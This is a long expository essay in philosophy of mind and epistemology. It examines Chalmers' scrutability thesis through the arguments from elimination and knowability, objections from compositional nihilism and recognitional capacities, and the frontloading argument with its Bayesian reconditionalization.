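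Things might also have a hidden composition. The liquid could be XYZ, or the oak a very good plastic imitation. The microphysical truths in P exclude this down to the last molecule. (If the universe contains both H2O and XYZ, Ana also needs I to tell her which of them is the liquid around her.)

Finally, Ana's neighbour might act thirsty but feel nothing at all. That would make "My neighbour is thirsty" false, at least if thirst is a feeling, along with any truth that depends on how things look or taste to him. Whether or not P excludes this, Q does, because Q specifies what the neighbour experiences.

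The argument from elimination does not rule out hypotheses that only add something to the world, such as ghosts in the attic, but these do not make any positive truth false.

### Other minds and other trees

Chalmers remarks that there is a sceptical problem of other minds but no sceptical problem of other trees. A sceptic about the external world doubts trees as well, but she does so by doubting things she would learn from P, for instance that there is anything solid in the garden.

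Suppose that Ana knows every physical truth about her neighbour and about an oak. She can still make sense of the idea that her neighbour feels nothing. But she also knows the oak's shape, what its cells are like, how it grew from an acorn and which other oaks it descends from, and it is hard to see what she would be asking if she asked whether it was a tree. This is why the base has a separate part for experience but not for trees.

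### Particles arranged like trees

Some metaphysicians think they can describe a world in which every particle is in its usual place and there is no oak. If compositional nihilism is true, particles can be arranged like a tree without making up a tree. In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Schaffer (2017) uses this view to argue that even the simplest step from parts to wholes is not a priori. His example is the step from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to an H2O molecule. Earlier disputes were mostly about the next step, from H2O to water. If nihilism is true, there are no H2O molecules in the example of Ana's glass, and presumably no glass either.

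Nihilism and its opposite, universalism, both seem to be consistent. Universalism holds that any things compose something, even one person's head and another person's legs. Schaffer points out that a world with a single atom satisfies both theories, so each side has to accept that the other's theory is consistent. A world with three bonded atoms and nothing else is just as easy to describe. He asks how an ideal mind could know, just by reflection, that our world isn't like that.

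Grasping the concept of a molecule doesn't help, in Schaffer's view, because it is the concept of a single thing. On an analysis of the concept, x is an H2O molecule if x has certain parts, bonds and mass, but this leaves open whether there is such an x. A Cosmoscope doesn't help either, because its picture of the three atoms is the same whether or not they compose anything. Schaffer suggests that this is partly why the step seems obvious, since people easily confuse two cases that look alike.

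Even if the atoms do compose something, we can still ask what it is like. Schaffer invents a view called zeroism, on which composite things exist but have no mass, no location and no effects. He doesn't find it plausible, but he sees no contradiction in it. It is even compatible with Newton's law F = ma, because the force on each composite thing is zero and so is its mass times its acceleration, while the atoms behave as before. Zeroism does conflict with the principle that the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but reflection alone could not have established that principle. It is true in Newtonian mechanics and false in special relativity, where the mass of a composite depends on the energies and momenta of its particles.

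Chalmers lists ontology among the hard cases in *2010 Lecture 5*. Yet "There is an oak in the garden" is an ordinary truth, and it seems to imply that something with parts exists. Chalmers could say that it doesn't, because in everyday speech the sentence is true as long as particles in the garden are arranged in the right way. Ana could then agree that there is an oak without taking a side on nihilism. This fits how people talk, but Schaffer takes the dispute to be about what exists, not about what words mean.

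His own position has a high price. Schaffer thinks that nobody can know nihilism to be false, with or without the help of experience. If so, it is hard to see how anyone knows that there are oaks, and the trouble is not special to scrutability. Someone who thinks that people do know this has to say how they exclude nihilism. Looking more closely at oaks won't do it if the garden would look the same either way, which makes a priori reflection a more attractive candidate than Schaffer allows. (It isn't the only candidate. Perhaps seeing an oak is enough for knowing that there is one, even though nihilists predict the same visual experience.)

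Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, grants for the sake of argument that nobody can exclude nihilism a priori. An ideal reasoner who knew where all the particles were could still work out that some of them are "arranged koala-wise", which means that there would be a koala if particles composed things in the way koalas require. But she plausibly could not work out that any were arranged "consciousness-wise". Composition is a poor model of how brains give rise to minds, so Rabin also restates the point in terms of grounding, and the contrast remains. The contrast is enough to defend the remark about other minds and other trees, but it doesn't show that "There is an oak" is scrutable, since "There are particles arranged oak-wise" is a weaker claim. Rabin also assumes that his readers take seriously the idea that physics a priori entails ordinary facts, which Block and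 Stalnaker would not grant.

### Putting composition in the base

Chalmers could answer more simply that the base settles the matter. His 2012 version of P describes bodies of every size. If P includes the truth that a four-tonne body with a certain branching shape stands in the garden, both nihilism and zeroism contradict P. A critic would then have to deny that this body, which consists of living cells and grew from an acorn, is an oak, and nihilism gives her no reason to deny it. If nihilism is true, P contains no truths about such bodies, but "There is an oak" isn't true either, so the scrutability thesis, which concerns only truths, doesn't have to account for it.

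The other way is to keep P microphysical and add general principles about composition. One principle would specify when things compose something, and others would specify how the properties of wholes depend on their parts. For mass in Newtonian mechanics, the principle gives

m(H2O) = m(H₁) + m(H₂) + m(O)

For other properties, such as whether one liquid mixes with another in all proportions, the principle may have to take account of everything about the parts and their arrangement. Schaffer thinks reasoners need substantive principles at every step from the more to the less fundamental in the concrete world, and that there may be many different principles.

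A few rules that use only "part" and the vocabulary of physics would add one family of expressions to the base, but separate rules for oaks, kettles and so on would make it no longer compact. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises a related objection to Chalmers and Jackson. It argues that a competent thinker can pass from microphysics to macroscopic truths only if she has principles that link the two levels, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without trivializing their position. This objection is fair against a rule about oaks but much weaker against a general rule about parts and wholes, since someone who knows the general rule still has to work out where the oaks are.

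Making either addition means giving something up. If nihilism is coherent, microphysics and a grasp of concepts are not enough to establish that there are oaks, and Chalmers and Jackson's 2001 argument about reductive explanation needs more than they gave it. It also becomes harder to argue that consciousness is a special case because deriving it from physics requires extra laws, since deriving molecules from physics would require extra principles too. Rabin's reply is meant to restore that difference. The scrutability thesis survives, because its base need not be microphysical, but the reasoner then learns that there are large bodies from the base itself, without having refuted nihilism.

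### From knowledge to certainty

People ordinarily know things without having excluded every possible error. Ana knows that there is water in her glass, even though she hasn't checked for an elaborate hoax. The elimination argument sets a higher standard. Let H₁ to Hₙ be hypotheses that cover all the ways in which M could be false, no two of which can be true together. Then

cr(M | PQI) = 1 − [cr(H₁ | PQI) + … + cr(Hₙ | PQI)]

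If there are four such hypotheses and Ana gives each a credence of 0.001, her credence in M is 0.996. That may be enough for knowledge, but it isn't certainty. If PQI *contradicts* all four, as the argument claims, each term is zero and her insulated credence in M should be 1.

So the argument establishes conclusive scrutability only where the base excludes every rival hypothesis outright. The base may not exclude the caloric fluid that deRosset imagines. The Cosmoscope user dismisses the fluid on grounds of simplicity, but such grounds usually make a hypothesis improbable without contradicting it. Chalmers suggests that PQTI describes a simple world, so that the user can infer simplicity from the base. deRosset answers that a world with caloric fluid could be fairly simple too. The user would need to know that the causes of heat in particular have a simple structure. Unless the "that's-all"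 clause can exclude the fluid, the user may be in a position to know what temperature is but not to be certain of it.

An appeal to simplicity is also risky for anyone who wants to say that oaks exist. Nihilists often defend their theory as simpler than its rivals because it posits no composite things.

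## The argument from knowability

People know a great many ordinary truths without having ruled out every rival hypothesis. Chalmers' argument from knowability starts from this everyday knowledge. For a given subject s, it runs:

1. Every ordinary truth is either knowable for s or unknowable for s.
2. Every ordinary truth that is knowable for s is scrutable from PQI for s.
3. If the ordinary truths that are knowable for s are all scrutable from PQI for s, so are the unknowable ones.
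4. So every ordinary truth is scrutable from PQI for s.

The first line is trivial, so everything depends on the claim about knowable truths and on the step from those to the rest.

A truth is knowable for s if s could find it out for herself by perception, introspection and ideal reasoning, even if she would first have to travel, dig or build instruments. It is knowable for Ana that the milk in her cellar has turned sour, even if she never goes down to check.

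Chalmers does not let s rely on testimony. Suppose a trustworthy stranger tells Ben that a kangaroo has escaped from the zoo. On some theories of testimony, Ben can know this simply on the stranger's word, so the ground of his knowledge is a statement about a kangaroo. Such statements can contain any word in the language, but the argument needs grounds with a narrow vocabulary. Excluding testimony costs little here, since Ben could go and look for the kangaroo. (The exclusion can't sensibly stop him from listening to how people use words, or he could never find out what anybody is called.)

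Heck notes that Chalmers doesn't specify what kind of possibility "could" expresses when he calls a truth knowable. The choice mostly changes how many truths each premise of the argument has to cover. If Ana could have lived anywhere and at any time, nearly every ordinary truth is knowable for her, and few are left for the step to unknowable truths. If she has to start from her own village in 1700, most truths are unknowable for her, and that step has to cover nearly everything.

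### Core evidence

The claim about knowable truths depends on the notion of core evidence. Chalmers defines this in his glossary as including introspective evidence about one's own experiences, and perhaps about one's beliefs and desires, as well as perceptual evidence about the primary and secondary qualities of things in one's surroundings. Primary qualities are mass and properties of space and time, such as shape. Secondary qualities are colours and their counterparts in the other senses, such as smells.

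Suppose Ana comes into her kitchen and finds a jug in pieces, milk on the floor and a trail of white paw prints leading to the door. She knows the cat knocked over the jug. Her core evidence includes brown fragments with certain curves, a spreading white patch and small white marks at regular intervals, but nothing about cats or jugs. It also includes what she saw on earlier days, such as a small furry grey shape that jumped onto tables and left marks like these.

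Chalmers uses the model of a proof to explain what knowledge rests on. One writes down the conclusion, then the beliefs that directly support it, then whatever supports those, until one reaches the grounds, which rest on nothing further. Heck compares this with Frege's account of a full justification, though Chalmers also allows steps that are not deductive. In Ana's case, "The cat knocked over the jug" rests partly on "Those are paw prints", which rests in turn on the shapes and on what she has seen before.

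The Core Evidence thesis is that *all* knowledge rests on grounds of this sort. Many philosophers reject it. Some think that perception has richer content, so that Ana may see that there is a cat on the table without basing this on anything about grey shapes. Others think that some knowledge depends on habits of inference that people get from experience, and would not get from core evidence and a priori reasoning alone.

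Chalmers therefore relies on the weaker Core Knowability thesis, which requires only that someone *could* know each knowable, non-Fitchian ordinary truth on the basis of core evidence. If Ana simply sees that there is a cat on the table, the Core Evidence thesis is false, but the Core Knowability thesis may still be true, because she could also have worked this out from the thing's shape, fur and movement, and from what her neighbours call such things.

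The weaker thesis is enough because scrutability concerns what a reasoner is in a position to know, and one good route to a truth puts her in that position, even if nobody usually takes it. Similarly, a theorem is provable even if most people who believe it read it in a textbook.

"Water is H2O" is a harder test, since nobody's core evidence includes the composition of a molecule. But chemists can pass an electric current through water and see bubbles form at two wires, with about twice the volume of gas at one wire as at the other. They can also weigh the gases and see that one burns and the other relights a glowing splint. All of this is evidence about places, sizes, masses and colours, and people worked out the composition of water from evidence of this kind. But they needed a long chain of inference, and at several points they preferred a simple explanation to more complicated ones that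 fitted the same observations.

### From core evidence to PQI

PQI doesn't appear in the Core Knowability thesis, so Chalmers needs a few more steps, which Heck reconstructs in detail. If Ana could know about the cat on the basis of certain core evidence, then having that evidence would put her in a position to know, so the truth about the cat is inferentially scrutable from core evidence.

The next step replaces the evidence with the corresponding facts. Ana's evidence is that she sees a white patch on the floor, and the fact is that there is a white patch on the floor. Chalmers argues that experience supports further beliefs only by first supporting beliefs about what one perceives or feels. Once Ana knows that the patch is there, her later conclusions don't depend on whether she learned this by looking, so a subject who knew the facts in some other way could draw the same conclusions.

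Heck isn't entirely sure about this step. An experience might support a belief directly, perhaps because it contains detail that the subject never puts into words. PQI is fairly well protected against this worry, since Q specifies exactly what each experience is like. An ideal reasoner with the right concepts can therefore take account of the detail even if Ana never formed a belief about it.

The third step goes from knowing the facts to supposing them. If learning the facts would enable Ana to know that the cat did it, then even beforehand she can know that *if* those are the facts, the cat did it. Heck calls this little more than the logical rule of conditional proof. The rule can fail when the subject's learning something helps make the conclusion true, as in the example of the jar of 62 coins, but whether the cat did it doesn't depend on what Ana learns.

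Finally, the facts have to be in PQI or scrutable from it. Facts about Ana's experiences are in Q, and facts about shape, position and mass are in P. Facts about colours and smells are in neither, but Chalmers thinks it plausible that they are scrutable from PQI. If they aren't, he is willing to add truths about secondary qualities to the base.

Heck calls the argument dialectically weak. The Core Knowability thesis is so close to the conclusion that Heck finds it hard to imagine anyone doubting conditional scrutability without also doubting Core Knowability. Heck thinks the argument from elimination is by far the strongest argument for conditional scrutability.

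This criticism seems right about someone who has already thought about scrutability and rejected it. The argument is still useful to readers who haven't thought about it. Many people have no opinion about what follows from a description of all the particles, but believe that human knowledge of the natural world ultimately comes through the senses. They can learn from the argument that this belief gives them most of what they need to accept scrutability.

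### Chicken sexers, astronauts and horses' teeth

The main threat to the Core Knowability thesis comes from people who recognise things without being able to say how. The usual example is the chicken sexer, who can tell at a glance whether a day-old chick is male or female. She seems to know the chick's sex, but if she can't cite any shape or colour in support, it is unclear how her knowledge could rest on core evidence.

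One answer is that the same truth can be known in other ways. The sexer, or anyone else, can wait until the chick grows up and see whether it crows. This is all the Core Knowability thesis requires in this case. But this answer may not cover every case, since the chick may die tonight and leave no trace.

Chalmers' more general answer appeals to how people acquire such capacities. The chicken sexer learned hers by guessing the sex of many chicks and finding out which guesses were right. Those results support the belief that chicks which strike her as male are nearly always male, a belief she could form even if she never has. Together with her introspective evidence that *this* chick strikes her as male, that belief supports the conclusion that it is male. She therefore has a justification that starts from core evidence and doesn't require her to know which features of the chick she is responding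 to.

A child who recognises astronauts by their suits is a slightly different case. She sees a picture of someone in a bulky white suit and round helmet and immediately thinks "astronaut". Probably an adult once told her that people who dress like this are astronauts, and she has forgotten the conversation. The argument excludes testimony, so her grounds can't include what the adult said. But she could watch people in such suits climb into rockets and leave the Earth, and that would justify the same connection.

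Her case also shows how much a capacity can depend on the world around it. At a fancy-dress party, the child will mistake several classmates in spacesuits for astronauts. She recognises astronauts reliably only where most people in spacesuits are astronauts, and she could not work out where that is so by reflecting on the concept of an astronaut.

Some capacities do not come from a person's own experience. People may be born with certain tendencies, such as a readiness to see faces, because those tendencies served their ancestors well. The relevant experience was then their ancestors', but a person can usually still test the capacity herself. For example, the things that look like faces to her are normally attached to bodies that talk and answer questions.

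The remaining possibility is that someone acquires such an ability by luck. Suppose a man with no experience of horses starts judging their ages by their teeth after a knock on the head, and his judgments are accurate by coincidence. Neither his experience nor that of his ancestors explains his success. If he knows that a certain horse is nine years old, his knowledge does not seem to rest on core evidence.

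Philosophers disagree about whether the man knows the horse's age. Those who think reliability is enough for knowledge may say he does, while others will say he has no reason to trust these sudden opinions. Even if he knows, the case is a problem for the Core Knowability thesis only if nobody could know the horse's age in another way. Someone could have watched the horse since it was born, or the man could test himself on horses of known age.

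Chalmers also argues that lucky capacities like this are rare. Suppose that 80 percent of people's recognitional capacities are reliable. Suppose too that among capacities acquired by luck, the unreliable ones outnumber the reliable ones by four to one. If x is the share of all capacities that are both lucky and reliable, then the share that are lucky and unreliable is 4x. Only 20 percent of capacities are unreliable for any reason, so

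4x ≤ 20%, and therefore x ≤ 5%

Of every 100 capacities, 80 are reliable, and at most 5 are reliable by luck. So luck explains the reliability of at most one in sixteen reliable capacities.

Four to one is quite a cautious estimate of the ratio if lucky capacities are random. There are countless ways to sort horses by their teeth, and very few of them match the horses' ages. But the ratio could be lower among the capacities that people keep. A man whose guesses about horses are always wrong will probably stop making them once somebody corrects him. If this happened so often that lucky reliable and lucky unreliable capacities were equally common, the upper limit would be 20 percent. Chalmers could reply that a capacity that survives correction is no longer reliable by luck alone, because the person now has a record of success.

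The 80 percent figure is harder to check. Nobody has a list of human recognitional capacities, and it isn't obvious how to count them. Recognising oaks, recognising trees and recognising one particular oak might be three capacities or one. Anyone who estimates how many are reliable also has to use some of her own capacities to do so.

The calculation also doesn't rule out exceptions, though its bound of "at most 5 percent" makes them look marginal. The Core Knowability thesis covers *every* knowable ordinary truth, so it would be false if even one lucky capacity gave someone knowledge that nobody could reach by any other route. Chalmers in effect sets the remaining exceptions aside by stipulation.

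Heck doubts that they are rare enough for this to work. Research by the psychologist Susan Gelman and others suggests that children very early expect the world to contain natural kinds, which are groups of things, such as tigers or gold, that share a hidden nature. They expect this long before they could have enough evidence for it, and the expectation may be innate. If so, much of what people know, including that water is H2O, involves a strategy that none of their evidence supports.

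In Chalmers' terms, the expectation need not be lucky, because natural selection might explain why it is accurate. But the expectation is harder to test than the ability to spot a face, because a person who collects evidence that the world contains natural kinds will probably rely on it when she generalises from her samples. So the argument from how people acquire their capacities works well for chicken sexing but less well for the most basic habits of thought.

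### Truths that are out of reach

Ana can't know everything. Some things are too far away for her, such as a round pebble on a planet in another galaxy. Some happened too long ago, such as a certain dinosaur laying eleven eggs. Some are too large to survey. Fitchian truths would become false if she investigated them properly.

According to Heck, Chalmers' argument for extending the thesis to such truths is simply that the line between knowable and unknowable is highly contingent, and that the idealizations he has already made allow him to ignore it. Ana can know that a pebble on her windowsill is round, and if the argument so far is correct, this truth is scrutable from PQI. PQI describes the distant pebble in exactly the same terms. Ana is too far away to get the evidence about that pebble, but a reasoner who supposes PQI already has all the information that the evidence would have given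 Ana. The same goes for the dinosaur's eggs.

Fitchian truths are unknowable for a different reason, but as the example of Napoleon's hair showed, they can still be conditionally scrutable.

A critic could object that the argument generalizes from a biased sample, since it first establishes scrutability for truths that people can know and then extends it to truths that they can't. Whatever makes a truth unknowable might also make it inscrutable. Whether it does depends on why the truth is unknowable. A truth doesn't seem to become inscrutable just because it concerns something far away or long ago.

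deRosset reaches a similar result by way of the Cosmoscope, whose user can look over the shoulders of the people who discovered a truth. She can do almost as well with a truth that nobody discovered but somebody could have. No one watched the dinosaur lay its eggs, but the Cosmoscope can show the nest as a hidden observer would have seen it. deRosset therefore thinks the thought experiment makes a plausible case that "rather a lot – maybe everything" is conditionally scrutable.

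His "maybe" is appropriate, because this reasoning needs an actual or possible investigator to observe, and there is none if *nobody* could know the truth in question. This doesn't matter for most ordinary truths, since somebody else could usually have known what Ana can't. Anybody who lived on that planet could easily inspect the pebble.

There may be a few ordinary truths that nobody could know. Suppose that at least a billion billion planets have oceans, and that many of them are in regions so far apart that no signal can ever pass between them. No investigator could visit or hear from enough of them to know that there are so many. But an investigator in each region could know about the planets there, and PQI covers all the regions. A reasoner who supposes PQI needs only to add up the local results. The argument still works in this case because the unknowable truth consists of smaller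 truths that can be known.

The argument doesn't work where a truth would stay hidden even from someone with all the evidence. Williamson defends a view of vagueness on which there is a sharp line between being bald and not being bald, but nobody can know exactly where it is. If Tom is close to the line, "Tom is bald" may be true and unknowable. Telling a reasoner how many hairs Tom has, where each one grows and how everyone uses the word "bald" would not help her. The same obstacle that prevents people from knowing this truth would prevent an ideal reasoner from working it out, unless ideal reasoning can find the line where human reasoning can't.

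Chalmers can legitimately avoid this example because he sets vagueness aside as a hard case and prefers to say that borderline cases have no determinate answer. Still, the step to unknowable truths assumes that some possible evidence would settle them. The step is convincing when that evidence is out of reach, but it gives no reason to think that a truth is scrutable if all possible evidence would leave it open. It is unclear whether any such truths exist outside the hard cases, and the argument does not settle this.

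### Why the result is only conditional

When Ana supposes that there are white marks of a certain shape on the floor and concludes that a cat has been there, she relies on years of living with cats. The conditional version allows her to use that experience, but the a priori version does not.

The Core Knowability thesis might seem to solve this by itself. Ana's earlier experience of cats is core evidence too, and her grounds are supposed to include *all* the empirical evidence that her knowledge rests on. If everything she ever saw is among her grounds, it is hard to see what background knowledge could be left over.

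Heck answers that the thinker's ways of drawing conclusions may be left over too. An inference can be reliable in the actual world and in similar worlds without being reliable in every world. For example, a habit of expecting hidden natures works well in a world full of natural kinds but badly in a world without them. People may inherit such habits, pick them up from their culture, or acquire them from regularities about which they never form a belief. Someone who reasons this way depends on a fact about her world, even if she has no belief about that fact and no evidence for it.

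Chalmers explicitly allows such empirical inferences when he argues for conditional and inferential scrutability. The Core Knowability thesis therefore has a modest reading and a strict one. On the modest reading, the reasoning from core evidence to a truth may include these inferences. On the strict reading, every step must be a priori. Heck points out that the modest reading is enough for the argument from knowability, and that the same steps would lead to a priori scrutability on the strict reading. Chalmers claims only the conditional result at this stage.

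The strict reading is much harder to defend. For example, chemists who inferred the composition of water from bubbles and weights preferred simple explanations. The modest reading requires only that this preference be a reliable guide in our world, but on the strict reading it would have to be justified a priori. Otherwise, the chemists would need further core evidence from which they could infer that the world is simple in the relevant way, without relying on the same preference again.

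deRosset's caloric fluid leads to a related problem. If there were such a fluid and it caused people's sensations of heat, they would perceive it, so its presence would be a primary or secondary quality. The *absence* of caloric fluid would then be one of the facts about how those qualities are distributed, and with the help of that fact a reasoner could work out that temperature is molecular motion. But the last step of the argument requires PQI to supply every such fact, and PQI doesn't mention non-physical fluids at all. deRosset argues that even adding the "that's-all" truth, as Chalmers understands it, would not allow someone to work out a priori that the fluid is absent.

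## Frontloading: turning background knowledge into a supposition

The argument from knowability lets Ana use everything she has learned from years of living with cats. Block and Stalnaker object to the a priori version because they think nobody can do without such background knowledge. Their 1999 paper, *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, discusses the case of water. As Heck summarizes the objection, people may be able to know that if PQTI holds, water is H2O, but only from empirical background knowledge that the world is simple.

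Suppose Ana takes PQTI for granted. The liquid in her well then consists of H2O molecules, and from their behaviour she can work out why it flows, freezes and dissolves salt. She concludes that water is H2O. A rival hypothesis is that water is a further substance that always accompanies H2O. This is less simple, because it posits two substances where one would do, but it fits everything Ana has seen. If she rejects it because such extra substances have nearly always turned out not to exist, she is relying on experience.

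She could instead reject it because preferring the simpler of two hypotheses is part of reasoning well, whatever the world is like. The preference would then be a priori and the objection would fail. But philosophers disagree about whether it is a priori, and simplicity is only one example of background knowledge. Chalmers therefore wants an argument that works for any background knowledge a critic might name. Heck points out that this argument doesn't address simplicity in particular.

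### Suspending all empirical belief

Chalmers first gives a shorter argument. In the version from *Constructing the World Lecture 3* (Chalmers 2010), the user of a Cosmoscope gives up all her empirical beliefs before she starts. Ana no longer believes that there is water in her well or that the world is simple. The machine still shows her the rivers, the molecules and the people who drink from the rivers, so she can apparently still work out that if the world is like this, water is H2O. Her empirical beliefs therefore do not justify the conditional. If experience can justify a conclusion only by first justifying an empirical belief, it does not justify the conditional either.

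In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers calls this argument "somewhat flat-footed" and gives it less than two pages. The problem is that people can be wrong about which of their beliefs come from experience. Ana might give up her beliefs about wells and chemistry but still expect liquids that look alike to have the same composition. So in his lecture Chalmers claims only that no *obviously* empirical belief justifies the conditional. Heck adds that Chalmers and his critics disagree partly about what counts as an empirical belief.

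*Frontloading, Supposition, and Contraction* (2016) challenges the step from what someone can work out while suspending belief to what follows a priori. Contraction means giving up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. On the standard theory, a person who gives up E keeps the material conditional E ⊃ M for every M she believed. So if Ana gave up her core evidence, she would keep a conditional leading from that evidence to each of her old beliefs, however she had formed them. She would keep these conditionals because the theory removes as little as possible, so keeping them doesn't show that she could justify them without experience.

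Chalmers can require a more drastic suspension, in which Ana also gives up every conditional she cannot justify afresh. But we would then need to know which conditionals she can justify afresh, which was the original question.

### The frontloading move

Chalmers' main argument doesn't require anyone to set aside all her beliefs. Ben, for example, might know that his sister is home because her keys are on the hall table. He could set aside the question of whether the keys are there, suppose that they are, and reason as before to the conditional "If her keys are on the table, she is home". He would no longer need to have seen the keys, because he can reason from the supposition that they are there just as he did from the belief.

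Ben's conditional still depends on experience, since he also relies on knowing that his sister never goes out without her keys. He can add this to the antecedent too: "If her keys are on the table and she never goes out without them, she is home." If he moves *all* his relevant evidence into the antecedent, the conditional should no longer depend on any evidence.

Chalmers calls this frontloading. His principle is that if someone knows M with justification from E, she can know M conditionally on E with justification that does not depend on E. Applied to scrutability, it gives the following argument:

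1. Ana knows that if PQTI holds, then M, and her justification for this includes empirical evidence E.
2. So she can know that if PQTI *and E* hold, then M, with justification that does not depend on E.
3. If E was all the empirical evidence she relied on, she can know this longer conditional a priori.

Block and Stalnaker's example becomes "If PQTI holds and the world is simple, water is H2O". They could accept that this conditional is a priori, but its antecedent has an extra clause. In his slides on concepts, Chalmers says of any such E, "just put this in the scrutability base!" The base might not stay compact, though, because E could contain any word in the language.

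"Water is H2O" is also the usual example of a necessary truth that people can know only through experience. Frontloading would divide this knowledge into a priori knowledge of a conditional and empirical knowledge of its antecedent. Mikkel Gerken discusses this connection in *Frontloading and the Necessary A Posteriori* (2024).

Heck accepts the frontloading move for the sake of argument and criticizes how Chalmers then uses it. For doubts about the move itself, Heck refers to Neta (2014), *Chalmers's Frontloading Argument for A Priori Scrutability*, and to Schroeter's commentary. Chalmers replied to Neta, Schroeter and Stanley in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense* (2014).

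### The Bayesian form

In his lecture Chalmers calls the move "reconditionalization", after the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence. According to that rule, someone who learns E should adopt as her new credence in any claim X the credence she previously had in X on the supposition of E. If cr₁ stands for her credences before she learns E and cr₂ for her credences afterwards, then

cr₂(X) = cr₁(X | E)

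This fixes her new *conditional* credences too. Let D be a description of the world. Then

cr₂(M | D) = cr₂(M & D) / cr₂(D) = cr₁(M & D | E) / cr₁(D | E) = cr₁(M | D & E)

So her credence in M given D, after learning E, equals her earlier credence in M given D and E together.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. D is a short description that stands in for PQTI, M is "Water is H2O", and E is "The world is simple". Ana spreads her credence evenly over 1,000 possibilities:

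| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| D and M are both true | 80 | 10 |
| D is true and M is false | 0 | 10 |
| D is false | 420 | 480 |

Before she learns whether the world is simple, her credence in M given D is 90/100, or 0.9, which is below the 1 that conditional scrutability requires. When she learns E, she discards the right-hand column, and her credence in M given D rises to 80/80, or 1. Her credence in M given D *and E* was already 80/80 before she learned anything about simplicity, so learning E cannot be what justified that credence, although the rise makes it look as if experience justifies the conditional.

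An opponent can deny that Ana should learn by conditionalizing, or that Ana had any earlier credence in M given D and E. Chalmers accepts that the earlier credence is sometimes missing. For example, someone who gets the concept of a certain smell only by smelling it had no credences about that smell beforehand. Chalmers therefore restricts the principle to cases in which the earlier credence exists.

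The equation compares Ana's credences before and after she learns E, but Chalmers needs a claim about her justification at one time. Even after she learns E, she must have a justification that doesn't depend on E for being certain of M given D and E. He writes that the principle about two times "strongly suggests" this. The principle doesn't entail it, because two credences can be equal without having the same justification. Still, someone who thinks the justification does depend on E has to explain why Ana should have been certain of M given D and E before she learned E.

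Ana's earlier credences may also rest on older evidence. One can repeat the procedure with that evidence until one reaches the credences a reasoner should have before she has any evidence. But the laws of probability alone don't require her to start out certain of M given D and E. So the Bayesian form works against an opponent who accepts that Ana ends up rationally certain and attributes this to evidence. It does not refute someone who thinks rational people could begin with different credences and never reach certainty.

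### Causes, steps and reasons

Experience can contribute to someone's knowledge without justifying it. Chalmers says that it plays an *enabling* role when it only supplies a concept, as it does with "bachelor". An empirical claim E can play a *mediating* role, as when Ana infers E from PQTI and then infers M from E, so she doesn't need to know E beforehand. The conditional would be empirical only if E played a *justifying* role, in which Ana relied on E as a reason without inferring it from PQTI.

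To tell these roles apart, Chalmers suggests changing the description of the world so that E is false, and asking whether the reasoner can still reach a verdict. Suppose Ana considers a world in which the clear drinkable liquid is H2O in the lakes, XYZ in the rivers and some third compound in the wells, and each boils for a different reason. Ana can still judge that if this world is actual, "water" applies to several substances, much as people found that "jade" applies to two minerals. Her verdict cannot rely on the world being simple, because she is supposing that it is not.

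Chalmers concludes that if simplicity contributes to this verdict in the same way as to Ana's verdict about PQTI, it plays an enabling role, since a falsehood cannot ground knowledge. If simplicity contributes only when the description implies that the world is simple, it probably plays a mediating role. Block and Stalnaker would therefore have to deny that Ana can reach any verdicts about complicated worlds.

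According to Heck, Chalmers presents this test in the book as a way to deal with particular counter-proposals, not as an argument for the a priori version. It works well when the description spells out how the world is complicated, as with the three liquids, but less well for deRosset's caloric fluid, which PQI does not mention. Ana might handle every complication in a description and still need a reason to think that it leaves nothing out, which the "that's-all" clause is supposed to provide. The test is also not enough on its own when simplicity mediates the inference, because Ana's step from PQTI to the simplicity of the world must then be a priori as well.

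### Evidence that no sentence captures

Frontloading moves a sentence into the antecedent of a conditional, but Ana's evidence often consists of experiences rather than sentences. Chalmers can reply, as he does in the argument from knowability, that her further conclusions depend on what she perceives or feels, and that she can suppose this.

Sometimes an experience doesn't make her certain of any sentence. Suppose that a few confusing observations leave Ana with a credence of 0.9 that the world is simple, and that she could not state exactly what she learned from them. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers such cases. She keeps the relative sizes of the numbers within each column of the table but rescales the columns so that the left one has 90 percent of the total. Her credence in M given D is now

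(80 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2) / (80 × 1.8 + 20 × 0.2) = 146/148 ≈ 0.986

Her credence in M given D and E is still 1. Frontloading therefore doesn't require her to put the observations into words, as long as they affect her credence in M only by changing her credence in E.

A deeper problem comes from philosophers who think that when a wall looks red to Ana, the experience entitles her to believe that it is red, even though she had no earlier entitlement to believe "If the wall looks red, it is red". On this view, she gains the entitlement only by having the experience, not by supposing that she has it. If they are right, the frontloading principle has exceptions. But it would be strange if Ana had no rational opinion, before she saw the wall, about what its looking red would indicate. Defenders of frontloading must also accept an awkward consequence, that people have some reason to trust their eyes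 that does not come from experience.

This dispute affects the general principle more than it affects PQTI. A reasoner who supposes PQTI does not have to infer what a wall is like from how it looks, because P describes the wall's surface and Q describes what people experience when they look at the wall.

Chalmers' lecture also lists an objection from acquaintance, or direct awareness of something. A person may need an experience before she can understand part of Q, as with the smell of ammonia. On Chalmers' distinction, the experience lets her understand the supposition but is not her reason for anything she infers from it.

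### Habits of inference

Suppose Ana grew up among mountains and judges hazier hills to be farther away. She picked up this habit as a small child and has never formed a belief about haze. The habit could survive even if she suspended all her empirical beliefs. Plain frontloading also leaves it out, because no item of evidence corresponds to it. Heck suggests that Block and Stalnaker's objection might take this form. People's knowledge that water is H2O might then depend on the *fact* that the world is simple, not on their knowing it.

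Chalmers concedes that experience can shape an inference without justifying any belief about it. He replies that every such inference has a similar one that uses such a belief as a premise. Suppose Ana infers "That hill is probably the farther one" directly from "That hill is hazier". She could instead add "Hazier hills are normally farther away" as a second premise, and then frontload it like any other piece of background knowledge.

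This works for haze because S is specific enough to connect the premise with the conclusion. It is less clear that it works for simplicity. Ana can't infer from "The world is simple" which of two hypotheses about water is true, since a fairly simple world could contain an extra substance or two. She would still need a rule for applying the premise, and a critic could say that the rule comes from experience. A more specific premise, such as "No further substance accompanies H2O", would make the rule unnecessary, but it comes close to stating what she was supposed to work out.

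### Self-knowledge

Ana may not know what her evidence is. She has forgotten most of the occasions on which she saw water, and some of them may still support her beliefs. This is a serious problem for the argument from suspending belief, which requires her to identify her empirical beliefs to give them up. It is less serious for frontloading. If there is a complete body of evidence E on which her knowledge rests, the longer conditional exists whether or not she could list everything in E, and an ideal reasoner could consider it.

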